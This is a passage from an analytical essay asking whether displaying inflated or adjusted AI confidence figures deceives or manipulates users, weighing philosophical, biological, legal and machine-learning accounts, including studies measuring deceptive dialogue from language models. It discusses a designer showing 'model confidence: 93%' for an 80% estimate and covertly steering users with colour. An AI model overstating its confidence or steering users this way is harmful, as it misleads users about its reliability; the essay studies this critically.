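So far the score has measured the user's view of the system. A designer might reply that users care about paintings, and that what matters is the accuracy of their credence in "Baroque" after they take their own opinion into account.

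The user who is 85% sure of "Renaissance", but right only 70% of the time when that sure, shows how much this matters. When this user and the system disagree, the best credence in "Baroque" is 63%, if their mistakes are independent. Now suppose that the user combines the two opinions correctly but starts from their own inflated 85% and their own reading of the figure:

| Displayed figure | User's final credence in "Baroque" | Extra squared error |
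|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 0.098 |
| 88% | 41% | 0.047 |
| 93% | 52% | 0.013 |

The overshooting figure now does best, although it gives the user a less accurate view of the system than the correcting figure does. Users overrate themselves, and overrating the system partly offsets that. If we consider only what the user believes about the painting, the designer did not mislead them.

An accuracy-based definition must therefore specify what the credence is about, just as Lynch said that deception always concerns some particular matter. The designer has deceived this user about the system's reliability but made their view of the painting more accurate. That improvement depends on the user's overconfidence. Someone who correctly put their own chance of being right at 70% would, on seeing 93%, end up at 72%, which is about 9 points too high.

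### Averages over different users

Averaging over users can hide errors too. The next table gives the extra squared error in the perceived accuracy of the four users described earlier, supposing that they are equally common:

| User | Shown 80% | Shown 88% | Shown 93% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes figures at face value | 0 | 0.0064 | 0.0169 |
| Average newcomer | 0.0007 | 0.0061 | 0.0134 |
| User in the worked example | 0.0056 | 0 | 0.0035 |
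| Sceptical user | 0.0226 | 0.0046 | 0 |
| Average | 0.0072 | 0.0043 | 0.0085 |

A designer who wanted to make users as accurate as possible on average would show 88%. But it would be odd to say that the designer didn't mislead users who take the figure at face value just because sceptical users became more accurate.

The average is still relevant to the designer's aim. A designer who shows 88% to reduce the total error foresees that the figure will mislead some users but doesn't need it to mislead them.

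### When users have learned to decode the figure

Sobel points out that inflated claims need not deceive anyone who expects them. Readers of recommendation letters know that referees exaggerate, and if these readers discount the praise correctly, they end up with accurate beliefs even though the letters contain lies. Bertomeu and Cheynel likewise hold that a predictable bias can't deceive a rational receiver.

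Fallis and Lewis accept a surprising consequence of this view, that a deceptive signal can stop being deceptive once its receivers adapt to it. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. When the mimicry began, the signal made males think that a mate was much more likely than a predator. Once the males' responses have adapted, they can infer from the signal only that a mate or a predator is nearby, each as likely as it usually is. Fallis and Lewis call the predator's signal at that stage sneaky rather than deceptive, though they admit that it seems deceptive.

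People can adapt to confidence figures in a similar way. For each displayed figure, Li and Steyvers compared how often the AI was right with how often people judged it right. The average gap between the two shrank significantly in all four groups over 50 trials. By the end, their model's estimates of perceived accuracy closely matched the AI's real accuracy in every group except the one with the reversed scale.

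A user who has learned to read 93% as 80% is no longer wrong about the system's reliability, so on the accuracy test the figure has stopped misleading them about it. They may still be wrong about what the model estimated. The figure also misleads new users until they learn to discount it, so a product that keeps gaining users may never reach the point that the fireflies did.

Once users have learned to discount the figures, an honest figure can mislead them. Suppose the user in the example learned to read 93% as 80% entirely by lowering their baseline trust. If the designer then goes back to the honest 80%, the user reads it as 63%, and the extra squared error is 0.028, five times what it was before the designer changed anything. Bertomeu and Cheynel make the same point about literally true messages sent to people who expect a bias. A designer who wants to stop inflating the figures would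 therefore have to tell users about the change.

Modest exaggeration may also be harder to detect than gross exaggeration. Trpin and colleagues simulated a rational agent estimating a coin's bias from its tosses and a liar's predictions. In the long run, the agent suffered more epistemic damage from a liar who was unsure of the outcomes than from one who told outright lies. Predictions that the liar only partly disbelieved often came true, so the agent trusted them for longer. The simulated liar predicted outcomes without stating probabilities, but a display that shows 93% has a similar advantage because four in five of its answers are right.

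## Whether steering a person's response is deception or manipulation

A user may accept an answer out of habit when it turns green, without thinking it more likely to be right. Scoring rules don't penalize this kind of belief-neutral shift. If the designer has deceived this user, deception doesn't require a false belief about accuracy. Otherwise the better word may be manipulation, which philosophers often define as influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion. Since 2018, several philosophers have been debating how deception and manipulation are related.

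### False beliefs without deception

In *Manipulation and Deception*, Cohen (2018) argues that convincing someone of a falsehood is deception, but merely causing them to have a false belief is not. In the main example, a drug company makes its tranquilliser blue because people associate blue with calm, and customers come to think the pills are stronger than a rival's otherwise identical orange ones. The company intended that false belief, but Cohen holds that it deceived nobody, because a colour is neither true nor false. Similarly, a homeowner makes a house smell of pine, and buyers value it above the market price. They see the house as it is, and can keep the scent if they like it.

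Cohen explains these cases by how judgement goes wrong. A deceiver gives false information to someone whose judgement is working normally, while a manipulator interferes with the judgement itself, for instance by overloading or distracting it. So people can manipulate others with true statements. Suppose one shop's sign announces a 3% surcharge for paying by card. The shop next door has the same terms, but its sign describes them as a discount for cash because the owner knows many customers will wrongly conclude that the second shop is cheaper. Both signs are accurate, so on Cohen's view the second shop's owner manipulates customers without deceiving them.

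Even telling a falsehood is not always enough to deceive someone. The listener must also take the falsehood to justify the belief. A might tell B a falsehood so implausible that B doesn't take A's word for it. B then reasons that A would never risk saying it unless it were true, and ends up believing it, as A had planned. Cohen calls this manipulation, because B relied on a misjudgement of A's boldness and not on A's statement.

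An overshooting shift meets that condition when the screen shows "model confidence: 93%" and the user overrates the system because of it. The correcting shift is harder to classify, because Cohen makes an exception for falsehoods that serve accuracy. According to Cohen, a falsehood is not deception if the exact truth would give listeners a false overall picture and the speaker rightly judges that the overall picture is what listeners care about. For example, someone who has lived through a very improbable series of events may have to change some details to be believed. Cohen also mentions an official who took the minutes of the British War Cabinet during the Second World War. The discussions were often incoherent, so the official wrote down what ministers had meant to say, which included working out when a general who said "China" meant Russia.

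Cohen's exception covers only unavoidable falsehoods, so it may not cover the correcting shift. The designer could argue that it does, because an honest 80% would leave the user in our example thinking 73%, and that user probably cares more about the answer's chance of being right than about what the model computed. But a designer who could add "about 80 of every 100 answers like this are right", and expect users to understand it, doesn't need to show 88%. Cohen also allows that a speaker with a further aim of influencing people may still be manipulating them, and the designer does want to influence how much users rely on the system.

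### Deception without a false premise

Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville reply to Cohen with their response-based account in *Deception (Under Uncertainty) as a Kind of Manipulation*. They argue that some manipulators use a person's reasoning without interfering with it. On their view, deceiving someone who is unsure means covertly manipulating that person's response, with or without a false premise. If the manipulation is not covert, they do not count it as deception.

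An invented military case shows the appeal of this view. A general plans to cross the mountains by one of two passes, and the enemy thinks each equally likely. Campfires at one pass would give the army away, so the general has fires lit at both. The enemy knows that either set of fires may be a decoy, still thinks the passes equally likely, and divides its forces. It has formed no false belief, but most people would still say the general deceived it. Krstić and Saville's account can explain why, since the general covertly controlled how the enemy responded. Mahon could answer that the general only kept the enemy ignorant.

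The account's implications for confidence figures depend on what counts as a response. If a response is a change in belief or credence, the account differs little from the accuracy-based definitions, and a belief-neutral shift is not deception. If any change in conduct is enough, the belief-neutral shift is deception, but so is playing fast music in a café to make customers eat quickly and leave. Krstić and Saville's emphasis on reasoning better fits an intermediate reading, in which a response is a decision that someone reaches by reasoning from what they see or hear. The enemy's decision to divide its forces is a response in this sense, but eating faster because of the music is not.

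Krstić no longer thinks that deception should be understood as a kind of manipulation. In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Krstić credits this change of mind to arguments by Don Fallis and by Marc Artiga and Cédric Paternotte, and defends the functional analysis instead. Krstić also distinguishes a deception from what the deceiver gains by it. Suppose someone tells you that an uncle in Nigeria has left you a fortune, and asks for $10 to cover the transfer fee. The deception is making you believe in the uncle. Getting the $10 is only its result, because you might pay even if you knew the story was a trick. By the same reasoning, getting a user to accept an answer isn't enough to deceive them.

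### Overlapping categories

Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, argues that deception and manipulation overlap but that neither includes the other. Radim Bělohrad holds that all manipulation is deceptive because manipulators hide their intentions and so create false beliefs about those intentions. Cohen replies that people often manipulate others openly. For example, during an argument about whether to go camping, one parent calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The other parent sees what is going on and gives in anyway.

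Cohen also denies that hiding an intention is always deceptive. Nicole needs a shelf and is about to buy one when she remembers her neighbour Isaac, who used to take pride in his carpentry and has felt worthless since a stroke. She asks him to make it. Isaac thinks she wants his help, but her real aim is to help him. Cohen thinks Nicole manipulates Isaac without deceiving him, since she does need a shelf and neighbours don't owe each other a full account of their motives. This seems to be deception under Krstić and Saville's definition, because Nicole's manipulation is purposeful and covert.

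Cohen's verdict on Nicole is easier to accept, and it supports the earlier conclusion that a false belief about someone's purpose is weak grounds for calling something deception. It doesn't help a designer who shows "model confidence: 93%", because that label, unlike Nicole's request, is false. A belief-neutral shift is more like Nicole's request, because the designer mainly hides the reason for turning the answer green.

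Cohen argues that deception need not be manipulative, and gives the example of Smith, who is in a bad mood when a stranger asks whether the street leads to the market. Smith knows, but says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. In Cohen's view, Smith deceives the stranger without manipulating them, because manipulators pay attention to how their targets think and play on it, while Smith pays the stranger as little attention as possible. Cohen admits that this argument is suggestive and not a proof. Anyone who regards all covert control as manipulation can say that Smith manipulated the stranger into walking on.

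Another of Cohen's examples is less convincing. Larry makes up stories for pleasure and doesn't care what effect they have on people. Cohen counts this as deception without manipulation, because Larry doesn't intend to influence anyone. But Cohen's 2018 paper described deception as intentionally convincing someone of a falsehood, and Larry isn't trying to convince anybody.

Adjusting a confidence figure is very different from Smith's lie. The method of Vodrahalli and colleagues relies on predicting how people will respond, and Cohen considers similar attention to people's minds typical of manipulators. A designer who uses it to plan a shift that overshoots would be both deceiving and manipulating users. A designer who printed 93% beside every answer to avoid computing an estimate would be more like Smith.

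### Evidence instead of communication

Fallis objects that Cohen's definition excludes clear cases of deception, and proposes to define deception in terms of evidence. A false clue could count as deception under Fallis's definition but not under Cohen's. Suppose a burglar leaves another man's glove at the scene, and the police arrest the glove's owner. The burglar has surely deceived them, and the glove is easy to describe as misleading evidence. But it is hard to describe it as communicating a falsehood, because no convention gives a dropped glove a meaning, as one arguably does for packing a suitcase, and the police don't think anyone is telling them anything.

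Wehofsits (2023) combines the two ideas in *The relationship between self‐deception and other‐deception*. On this account, the deceiver uses a communicative act to supply evidence they believe to be fake or insufficient, and the other person adopts or keeps a belief because of it. A labelled 93% would meet this condition if the user concluded that the model had estimated 93%.

Fallis also rejects Cohen's claim that deception is morally more serious than manipulation. Fallis thinks that Cohen's "non-deceptive manipulation" is even more common than Cohen suggests, especially online. Cohen's claim would then imply that much of what happens on the internet is morally better than old-fashioned deception, which Fallis finds hard to accept.

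Cohen's reason for the claim is that we have a duty not to communicate falsehoods, but at most a weaker duty to make sure that other people's judgement doesn't lead them astray. Cohen adds that nobody could disclose every small influence, since the drug company would have to explain the pill's size, brand name, packaging and leaflet wording as well as its colour. This partly excuses the designer's choice of green, because a screen has to have some colours, but it doesn't excuse showing 93%, because the designer didn't have to show a number that differs from the model's estimate.

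Defenders of the traditional definition can reject the category of non-deceptive manipulation that aims at false beliefs. The drug company wanted customers to overrate its pills, and they did, which is enough for deception on the traditional definition. Even if the company also interfered with their judgement, it could still have deceived them, because one act can do both. On Krstić's functional analysis, this also seems to be deception if the company keeps the pills blue because the colour makes customers overrate them.

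These arguments have limited bearing on the belief-neutral shift. The blue pill, the pine scent and the shop sign all give people false beliefs, and the dispute is over whether causing false beliefs in these ways is deception. A belief-neutral shift doesn't change how accurate the user thinks the answer is, so even if the drug company deceives its customers, it doesn't follow that the designer deceives the user.

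### Acting on a claim without believing it

People can act on a claim that they don't believe. Philosophers including L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman distinguish believing a claim from accepting it, which means using it as a premise when deciding what to do. A builder might accept the highest estimate of a job's cost when budgeting, while thinking that the job will probably cost less. Stokke (2015) describes a similar notion from Robert Stalnaker, on which accepting a claim implies neither that it is true nor that the person believes it.

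In the painting case, a museum worker with 500 paintings to catalogue may accept "Baroque" for the catalogue while remaining unsure. Turning the confidence figure green could change what the worker accepts without changing what they believe. On a response-based account, this acceptance could be the response that the designer manipulates. Unlike a customer's faster eating, it is a change in the person's thinking.

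*Betting on Scams* (Levy 2025) argues that some fraud victims hand over large sums because of a story they think is very likely false. One of them, Eve, was lonely and in poor health when she met "Michael" on a dating app. He claimed to be a soldier in South Sudan and sent her a picture of a rusty box full of gold bars. She didn't pay the £5,000 he wanted to ship the gold to England, but she repeatedly sent smaller sums, including £1,200 towards his journey to join her. After supposed kidnappers demanded a ransom of about £10,000, she went to the police, who searched for his photographs online and showed her that he was a fraud.

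Levy suggests that victims who make such payments are placing a bet. Levy argues that belief can't explain the payments, because the stories are too implausible. A low credence can't explain them either, because when a lot of money is at stake, people concentrate and usually act on what they think most likely. A lapse of concentration might explain one payment, but hardly a series over weeks or months, when the victim has had time to sleep and think.

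The difficulty is that people rarely bet so much at such long odds. Levy answers that a lottery player bets on something that may happen in the future, while Eve was also betting that she already had a loving partner. Imagining that this might already be true is rewarding in itself, and paying makes it easier to keep imagining it.

Levy acknowledges that the idea is speculative and proposes an experiment. A partner known to lie a certain proportion of the time tells participants they have already won some money, which is hidden for now. Levy predicts that participants will stake more on this claim than on the turn of a card with the same chance of winning. If their credences were equal in the two cases, the result would show that a change in presentation can alter conduct without altering credence, as a belief-neutral shift is supposed to do.

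Victims like Eve can still be deceived. She learned the truth only when the police showed her the results of their search, so she must have given the story some credence until then. The fraudster knew the story was false and used stolen photographs to make it seem possible. Even if her credence never rose above 10%, it was further from the truth than it would have been without him. He exploited her loneliness, but he also misled her, and an accuracy-based account can explain why this counts as misleading without treating her payments as part of the deception.

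Levy's other main case is Charlotte Cowles, a financial journalist who put $50,000 in a shoe box and gave it to a stranger. She had told a man on the phone that she didn't even believe he was a CIA agent. But the callers had started with a plausible report that someone had stolen her identity, and kept her on the phone for nearly five hours. Levy thinks that exhaustion and fear help explain what she did, perhaps together with a bet that the callers were who they said they were. The callers had deceived her at the beginning, even if pressure influenced her more than the deception did by the end.

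A fraud victim who is exploited but not deceived would have to see that the story is almost certainly false, give it no more credence than the evidence supports, and pay anyway because the fantasy is comforting. It is hard to say what the fraudster has deceived such a victim about. If response-based accounts were right, the case should still look like deception, because the fraudster has successfully and covertly steered the victim. Instead, the more of the victim's mistakes we remove, the more natural it becomes to call the case exploitation.

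### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

Robert Noggle's account of manipulation, which *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes as the most influential, gives a broader way to classify such cases. According to Noggle, manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that the manipulators themselves think apply. Liars do this to people's beliefs, and a mother who makes her daughter feel guilty about a harmless decision does it to an emotion. On this account, deception looks like one kind of manipulation, a view that Cohen's story about Smith is meant to refute.

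The overshooting shift is manipulation on this account, because the designer thinks that 80% is the right credence in the system's answer and tries to give the user a credence of 86%. The correcting shift moves the user towards the credence that the designer thinks is right, so it is manipulation only if the designer also wants the user to be wrong about something else, such as the model's estimate. The belief-neutral shift might not be manipulation, because it changes no belief about accuracy and the designer may sincerely think that users should feel comfortable accepting an 89% answer.

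Cohen's 2018 definition of manipulation is more likely to cover the belief-neutral shift. It requires only that someone intentionally influences a person in a predictable direction by means that compromise good judgement. A colour that stops a user from checking an answer could compromise their judgement. But this is less clear if checking answers shown with 89% confidence is usually a waste of the user's time.

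It is also unclear whether nudges are manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if told that 90% of patients survive than if told that 10% die. Both statements are true and give the same information, as the two shop signs did. The entry raises the worry that nudges may be manipulative when they exploit biases people aren't aware of, and perhaps even when they only select which true information to present. Nutrition labels, for example, might subtly lead people to choose food for health rather than taste.

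A designer could use the same technique honestly by choosing between "80% likely to be right" and "20% likely to be wrong", since both are true. Changing 80% to 93% replaces a true figure with a false one, so comparisons with nudges support a designer's choice of wording and colour better than they support changing the number.

A designer could also find out whether the colour works only when people don't know its purpose. Cohen cites growing evidence that placebos can help patients even when doctors tell them the pills are placebos. A museum could tell its staff that answers with 89% confidence appear in green because checking them is rarely worthwhile. If the staff still accepted those answers, the museum could influence them openly, and Krstić and Saville would have no reason to call it deception.

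### Anthropic's rules for Claude

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, defines deception and manipulation separately. Deception is trying to create false beliefs that a person has not agreed to and would not agree to if they understood what was happening. Manipulation is trying to influence someone's "beliefs or actions through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". Under these definitions, changing only what people do can be manipulation but not deception. Because both definitions cover attempts, Claude could break either rule without succeeding, whereas deceiving in the ordinary sense requires success.

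Anthropic's examples of creating false impressions include technically true statements, deceptive framing and selective emphasis. By this standard, the shop that advertises a discount for cash would probably be deceiving its customers, though Cohen says it only manipulates them.

Under a separate rule, Claude should not express more or less confidence than it has. If Claude were 80% sure of an answer and said 93%, it would break this rule however users read the figure. Saying 88% as a correction would break it too. Applying the rule therefore doesn't require finding out what each user believes. But Anthropic's honesty principles apply only to Claude's own assertions, so they don't directly cover a designer whose software changes the number after the model has produced it. Anthropic does forbid businesses that build products on Claude from having it give users false information that could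 deceive them.

### What makes the green answer persuasive

The main objection to response-based accounts is that they count everyone who covertly steers people as a deceiver. The café owner who plays fast music would be as much a deceiver as one who lies about closing time, although only the customers who were lied to have grounds to complain about what the owner led them to believe.

The best reply is to count only responses that people make for reasons. That includes the enemy's response to the campfires, which gave them something to reason about, and excludes customers' response to the music, which gives them no reason to leave. A defender of the account can then say that the general deceives by secretly controlling what the enemy reasons from, even though the enemy draws no false conclusion.

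This reply implies that the simplest belief-neutral shift isn't deception, because a worker who accepts green answers from habit doesn't treat the colour as a reason for anything. For the shift to be deceptive, the colour would have to give the worker a reason to accept the answer without making the answer seem more accurate.

That could happen if the museum didn't hold staff responsible for mistakes in green answers, because green is supposed to mean that the model's estimate is at least 90%. A worker may then accept a green answer because the rule protects them, without thinking it any more reliable than one marked 89%. If the designer has raised the estimate from 89% to turn it green, the worker wrongly believes that the answer qualifies, and a usually trivial difference of one percentage point could decide who is blamed for a mistake.

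The accounts classify the two workers as follows:

| Account | Accepts green answers from habit | Accepts green answers because of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen (2018) | Not deception, but manipulation if the colour impairs judgement | Deception, because green conveys a falsehood under the rule |
| Response-based, any conduct | Deception | Deception |
| Response-based, reasoned responses only | Not deception | Deception |
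| Noggle | Probably not manipulation | Manipulation, if the designer wants the worker to be mistaken |
| Anthropic's definitions | Manipulation, if the colour bypasses rational agency | Deception, if the designer is trying to create the false belief |

A false-belief definition could also count the shift as deception in the case of the rule, so the response-based account adds nothing there. A worker who was unsure whether green answers always qualified would be more like the general's enemy. But the display would probably still make that worker too confident that this answer qualified, and an accuracy-based definition can cover that.

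In the case of habit, the designer deceives the worker only under the broadest response-based account, and under that account the café owner is a deceiver too. Manipulation is a more plausible charge, and it becomes stronger if the designer starts showing weaker answers in green, knowing that the worker would do better to check them.

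## Tests that look to the user's decisions and losses

Under response-based accounts, deception depends on whether the designer covertly steered the user, regardless of the outcome. Other tests measure what the user lost by being steered. The designer has a stronger defence under these tests, because the 93% figure was meant to help users get more answers right.

Whether it does so depends on how often a user is right without help, which can't be determined from the screen or the user's confidence. Two users might both be 85% sure of "Renaissance" and both read 93% as 86%. One is the overconfident user from the earlier example, who is right only 70% of the time when this sure. The other is well calibrated and right 85% of the time. The system is right on about 80% of such paintings.

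| Displayed figure | What both users do | Overconfident user's accuracy | Well-calibrated user's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 88% | Keep their own answer | 70% | 85% |
| 93% | Defer to the system | 80% | 80% |

If the system's mistakes are independent of the users' mistakes, the overconfident user disagrees with it on 38 paintings in 100. The system is right on 24 of those and the user on 14, so deferring gives the user 10 more correct answers. The well-calibrated user disagrees with the system on 29 paintings in 100 and is right on 17 of them, so deferring gives that user 5 fewer correct answers. If both kinds of user see the same screen, average accuracy rises when more than a third of them are overconfident.

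### When deception must do damage

Sobel distinguishes deception, which concerns beliefs, from "damage", which concerns results. A message is damaging if the receiver would have done better after a different message that the sender could have sent. Only harm that comes through the message counts, so someone who divides a sum of money and keeps half leaves the other person worse off than they might have been, but does no damage in Sobel's sense.

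Under the definition, whether a message is damaging depends on the true state of the world. For the overconfident user, 93% is therefore damaging on the 14 paintings where it replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and an honest 80% is damaging on the 24 where it leaves a wrong answer in place. The designer doesn't know which paintings are which, so it is fairer to average over all of them. By that measure, the honest figure is the damaging one, because this user gets 10 fewer answers right with it than with 93%. If damage were enough for deception, a designer who showed the model's actual estimate would be deceiving this user.

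Sobel identifies conditions under which deception must be damaging, without equating the two. One result concerns decisions with a single correct action in each state, where the receiver gains only by choosing it, as when someone has to name a painting's period. In such decisions, for every deceptive message there is another message after which the receiver would do at least as well. A second result covers any decision but requires what Sobel calls strong deception, where another message would have moved the receiver's beliefs straight towards the truth. If that message would also have changed the receiver's action, the strongly deceptive message is damaging. Both results assume that receivers choose the best action given their beliefs.

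The second result doesn't apply to the overshooting shift. After seeing 93%, the overconfident user overrates the system by 6 points and themselves by 15. Showing 88% would correct their view of the system but not of themselves, so it would not move their beliefs as a whole straight towards the truth. When two errors offset each other, removing only one can make the decision worse.

Sobel also proves that in equilibrium a sender who shares the receiver's goals never sends a damaging message. If another message would serve the receiver better, the sender would choose it. A designer who wants users to be right, and who knows each user well, would show 93% to the overconfident user and 80% to the well-calibrated one. The well-calibrated user loses because the designer shows everyone the same figure.

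*On the Relation Between Damage and Deception*, a later talk (Sobel, 2023), considers receivers who must accept or reject a proposal, which fits the choice of whether to defer. They gain from accepting a good proposal and lose from accepting a bad one. One belief is more deceptive than another if it makes a good proposal seem less likely to be good, or a bad one more likely to be good. Deception in this sense coincides exactly with damage. Suppose the proposal is to defer on paintings like this one. Deferring is good for the overconfident user, and the 93% figure makes it look good, so the figure does not deceive them, though it does deceive the well-calibrated user.

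Sobel still regards harm as a consequence of deception, not part of its definition. But on this approach, the receiver's decision determines which errors of belief count, and users face more than one decision. The overconfident user may later have to decide whether to pay for the system, and by then the 93% figure has made a system that is right 80% of the time look better than it is.

### Exploitation that helps the exploited

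Biologists often say that an animal deceives another only if the other is harmed. Most animal signals have no clearly false content, and without some further condition far too many of them would count as deceptive. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, replaces harm with strategic exploitation. A signal sent in one situation is deceptive if it meets four conditions:

- It elicits some behaviour in the receiver.
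- The receiver responds that way because the behaviour pays off in a different situation, which the signal makes more probable from the receiver's standpoint.
- The sender uses the signal as part of a regular strategy.
- Selection has maintained the strategy at least partly because of what the behaviour brings about in the actual situation.

The benefit can go to the sender or to the receiver. Birch's example is the pied babbler, a southern African bird. Adults make a purring call when they bring food, and nestlings learn to associate the call with food by the age of 14 days. In the days after the young leave the nest, adults also make the call just after an alarm, when they have no food. The fledglings come towards them because they associate the call with food, and this takes them away from the predator, which may save their lives.

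A display of 93% can work in the same way. Suppose a user has learned from honest systems that answers marked in the nineties are nearly always right, and so accepts them. The designer puts 93% on answers that are right 80% of the time, and the company keeps the display because users' results improve. If product testing counts as selection, the display deceives both users, even though the overconfident user gains from it. A correcting shift may not count as deception, because a user who learned from exaggerating systems to read 88% as 80% is responding in a way that worked well for answers that were right about 80% of the time.

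Birch's account can also count the case of the museum worker who accepts green answers from habit as deception. The worker formed the habit because accepting answers of 90% or more saved time at little risk, and the designer triggers it with an answer of 89%. Birch measures probability from the receiver's standpoint without requiring the receiver to have any degrees of belief, so it doesn't matter that the accuracy the worker perceives stays the same. Unlike the broadest response-based account, Birch's can separate this case from the café owner's fast music, which it can exclude unless customers learned to eat quickly because doing so benefited them in some other situation that the music suggests.

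It would be a mistake to rely much on this. A difference of one percentage point hardly makes a different type of situation. Birch is also defining a technical term for the study of animal behaviour, and says it matters little whether the definition agrees with everyday intuitions about deception. And exploitation in this sense can end once the overconfident user has benefited from accepting answers marked 93% in this same system, because that experience becomes part of the reason the user accepts them.

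### Deception as lost reward

Some computer scientists build the receiver's loss into the definition. Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, describe a speaker, Sam, who is selling a house to a listener, Luca. Luca hears what Sam says about the house, updates his beliefs, and decides whether to go to a viewing. They measure deception by regret:

regret = expected reward from acting on prior beliefs − expected reward from acting on beliefs after hearing the speaker

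(The paper's equation subtracts in the opposite order, which conflicts with its wording.) The speaker is deceptive if regret is positive, altruistic if it is negative and neutral if it is zero. The reward can be success at the task, the accuracy of the listener's beliefs, or a combination.

If the reward is the number of right answers, regret from the 93% display is −10 per 100 paintings for the overconfident user and +5 for the well-calibrated one. The designer therefore counts as altruistic towards the first and deceptive towards the second, although both users saw the same figure, formed the same view of the system and acted the same way.

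This measure also can't distinguish a falsehood from a truth that has the same effect. The designer could have told the overconfident user, "When you are this sure, you are right about 70% of the time." A user who believed that would also defer and be right 80% of the time, so regret would again be −10. But this user would have deferred for a good reason, without overrating anything.

The result also depends on the baseline. Abdulhai and colleagues compare the listener's reward with what the listener would have received without the speaker. Sobel objects to using prior beliefs as the baseline, because a message could then count as deceptive even if the receiver would have formed the same beliefs after any other message, and a sender might have no way to avoid deceiving. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), a study of artificial agents that bluff one another, compares the victim's reward with what they would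 have received had they seen through the bluff. In the painting case, the two reward baselines give the same result. If the overconfident user saw through the 93% and learned that the model had estimated 80%, they would go back to their own answer and be right 70% of the time.

Victims can't observe what they would have gained by detecting a bluff, so *ℵ-IPOMDP* approximates the loss by comparing the reward they receive with the reward they expected. This gives a different result for the overconfident user, who expects 86 right answers in 100 and gets 80. The approximation shows a 6-point shortfall even though the user is 10 points better off. It detects a disappointed expectation, which is closer to a false belief about the system than to a loss.

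Rewards can also be evidence of deception without defining it. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) looks for deception in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. The method extracts the deals players propose, calculates what each would be worth, and combines that value with features of the text to detect offers that are too good to be true.

### What people rate as deceptive

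The 2024 study by Abdulhai and colleagues tested these measures against human judgement. Fifty people rated how deceptive the speaker was in short scenarios about a house sale, a nutrition consultation and small talk between colleagues, with ten scenarios of each kind. The table shows how closely each type of regret correlated with their ratings:

| Scenario | Lost task reward | Less accurate beliefs | Both combined |
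|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Nutrition | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Colleagues | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

In every scenario, damage to beliefs predicted the ratings better than lost reward did. Adding lost reward improved the match, but the researchers fitted the combination by regression, and an extra variable usually improves a fit at least a little. They leave open whether it is deceptive to make someone's beliefs slightly worse overall while improving the beliefs that matter for the task, a description that fits the correcting shift well.

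A follow-up from October 2025 moves from short scenarios to whole conversations between language models. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, represent the world as a list of facts, each true or false, such as whether a house has a garage. In each message, the speaker may state a fact correctly, misstate it or leave it out. The listener starts with a belief b over the possible states s of the world and, after a message a, updates it by Bayes' rule:

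new b(s) ∝ π(a | s) · b(s)

Here π(a | s) is the listener's estimate of how likely the speaker would be to send that message if s were the true state. The model's listener is naive and assumes that each stated fact is true with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small. If ε is 0.1, a buyer who thought there was a 50% chance of a garage becomes 90% sure there is one when the seller mentions it. The listener then takes the action with the highest expected reward.

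The researchers compared five measures of deception. Language models acting as judges scored the conversations on each measure, and 20 people rated 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness:

| Measure | What it captures | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | How much further from the truth the listener's beliefs end up, per message | 0.79 |
| Deceptive regret | How much the listener's beliefs change per message, in any direction | 0.74 |
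| Deception count | Share of messages that the judge calls deceptive | 0.67 |
| Falsehood count | Share of messages that the judge calls false | 0.61 |
| Deception rating | Judge's average score from 1 to 5 | 0.58 |

Belief misalignment matched human judgement best, though its lead over deceptive regret was small and, with only 60 conversations, could be due to chance. The score rises when the buyer's beliefs move further from the truth, as when the seller's false claim about the garage increases the distance from 0.5 to 0.9. Deceptive regret has an obvious flaw, because it can be high even when the seller is honest. In one example, an honest seller corrects a buyer's two mistaken beliefs about a house. Belief misalignment falls, as it should, but deceptive regret is high because the buyer's beliefs kept changing.

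Despite its name, deceptive regret in the 2025 paper doesn't measure lost reward. The paper's model includes the listener's reward, but none of its five measures uses it. The result therefore supports measuring deception by its effect on beliefs rather than by counting false statements, but it doesn't compare belief-based measures with loss-based ones. The only direct comparison is from 2024, and it favours the belief-based measure. Raters in both studies judged other people's conversations, and someone who had gained or lost from the deception might judge it differently.

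Abdulhai and colleagues deliberately left out cases where one fact is a clue to another, although these cases are most like the designer's defence. In their example, a seller falsely says that a small house is big. The buyer infers that it has many bedrooms, which is true, so the lie has improved the buyer's belief about the feature they care about most. The researchers did not ask their raters whether that seller was deceptive.

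### How the law treats changed decisions

Laws against deception generally start from false belief. Klass (2018), in *The Law of Deception*, uses "deception" to mean conduct that wrongfully causes a false belief, and notes that American law rarely penalises manipulation that doesn't cause one. The word "wrongfully" excludes innocent accidents. A colleague who sees Klass carry an umbrella back to the office may wrongly infer that rain is forecast, but Klass had no duty to prevent the mistake. Under many laws, the person's decision also matters, and a changed decision might be required either instead of the misleading element or in addition to it.

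Under the US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) 1983 test, which the FTC (2016) restated, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is also material, meaning likely to affect their conduct or decisions about a product. The FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* treats injury as likely wherever a practice is material, because consumers would probably have chosen differently without the practice. The FTC need not prove that anyone was injured, according to a legal outline published by the advertising trade body ANA (2025).

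A product that shows consumers "model confidence: 93%" would probably meet this test. Reasonable users would take the figure for the model's own, and it is likely to change how they use the product. The overconfident user's 10 extra right answers would not excuse the designer. Sobel says that "damage" captures all three of the FTC's conditions, but in this user's case the figure is material because it changes what the user does, and not damaging because the change benefits the user.

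The FTC's standard may also cover the correcting shift. Sobel's talk discusses Machinima, a company that paid people to feature Xbox footage in their online videos and asked them not to mention the payments. There was no evidence that the reviews were false, but the FTC argued that viewers might have interpreted the reviews differently if they had known about the payments. Users who correctly read 88% as 80% might likewise give the figure less weight if they knew someone had chosen it for its effect on them.

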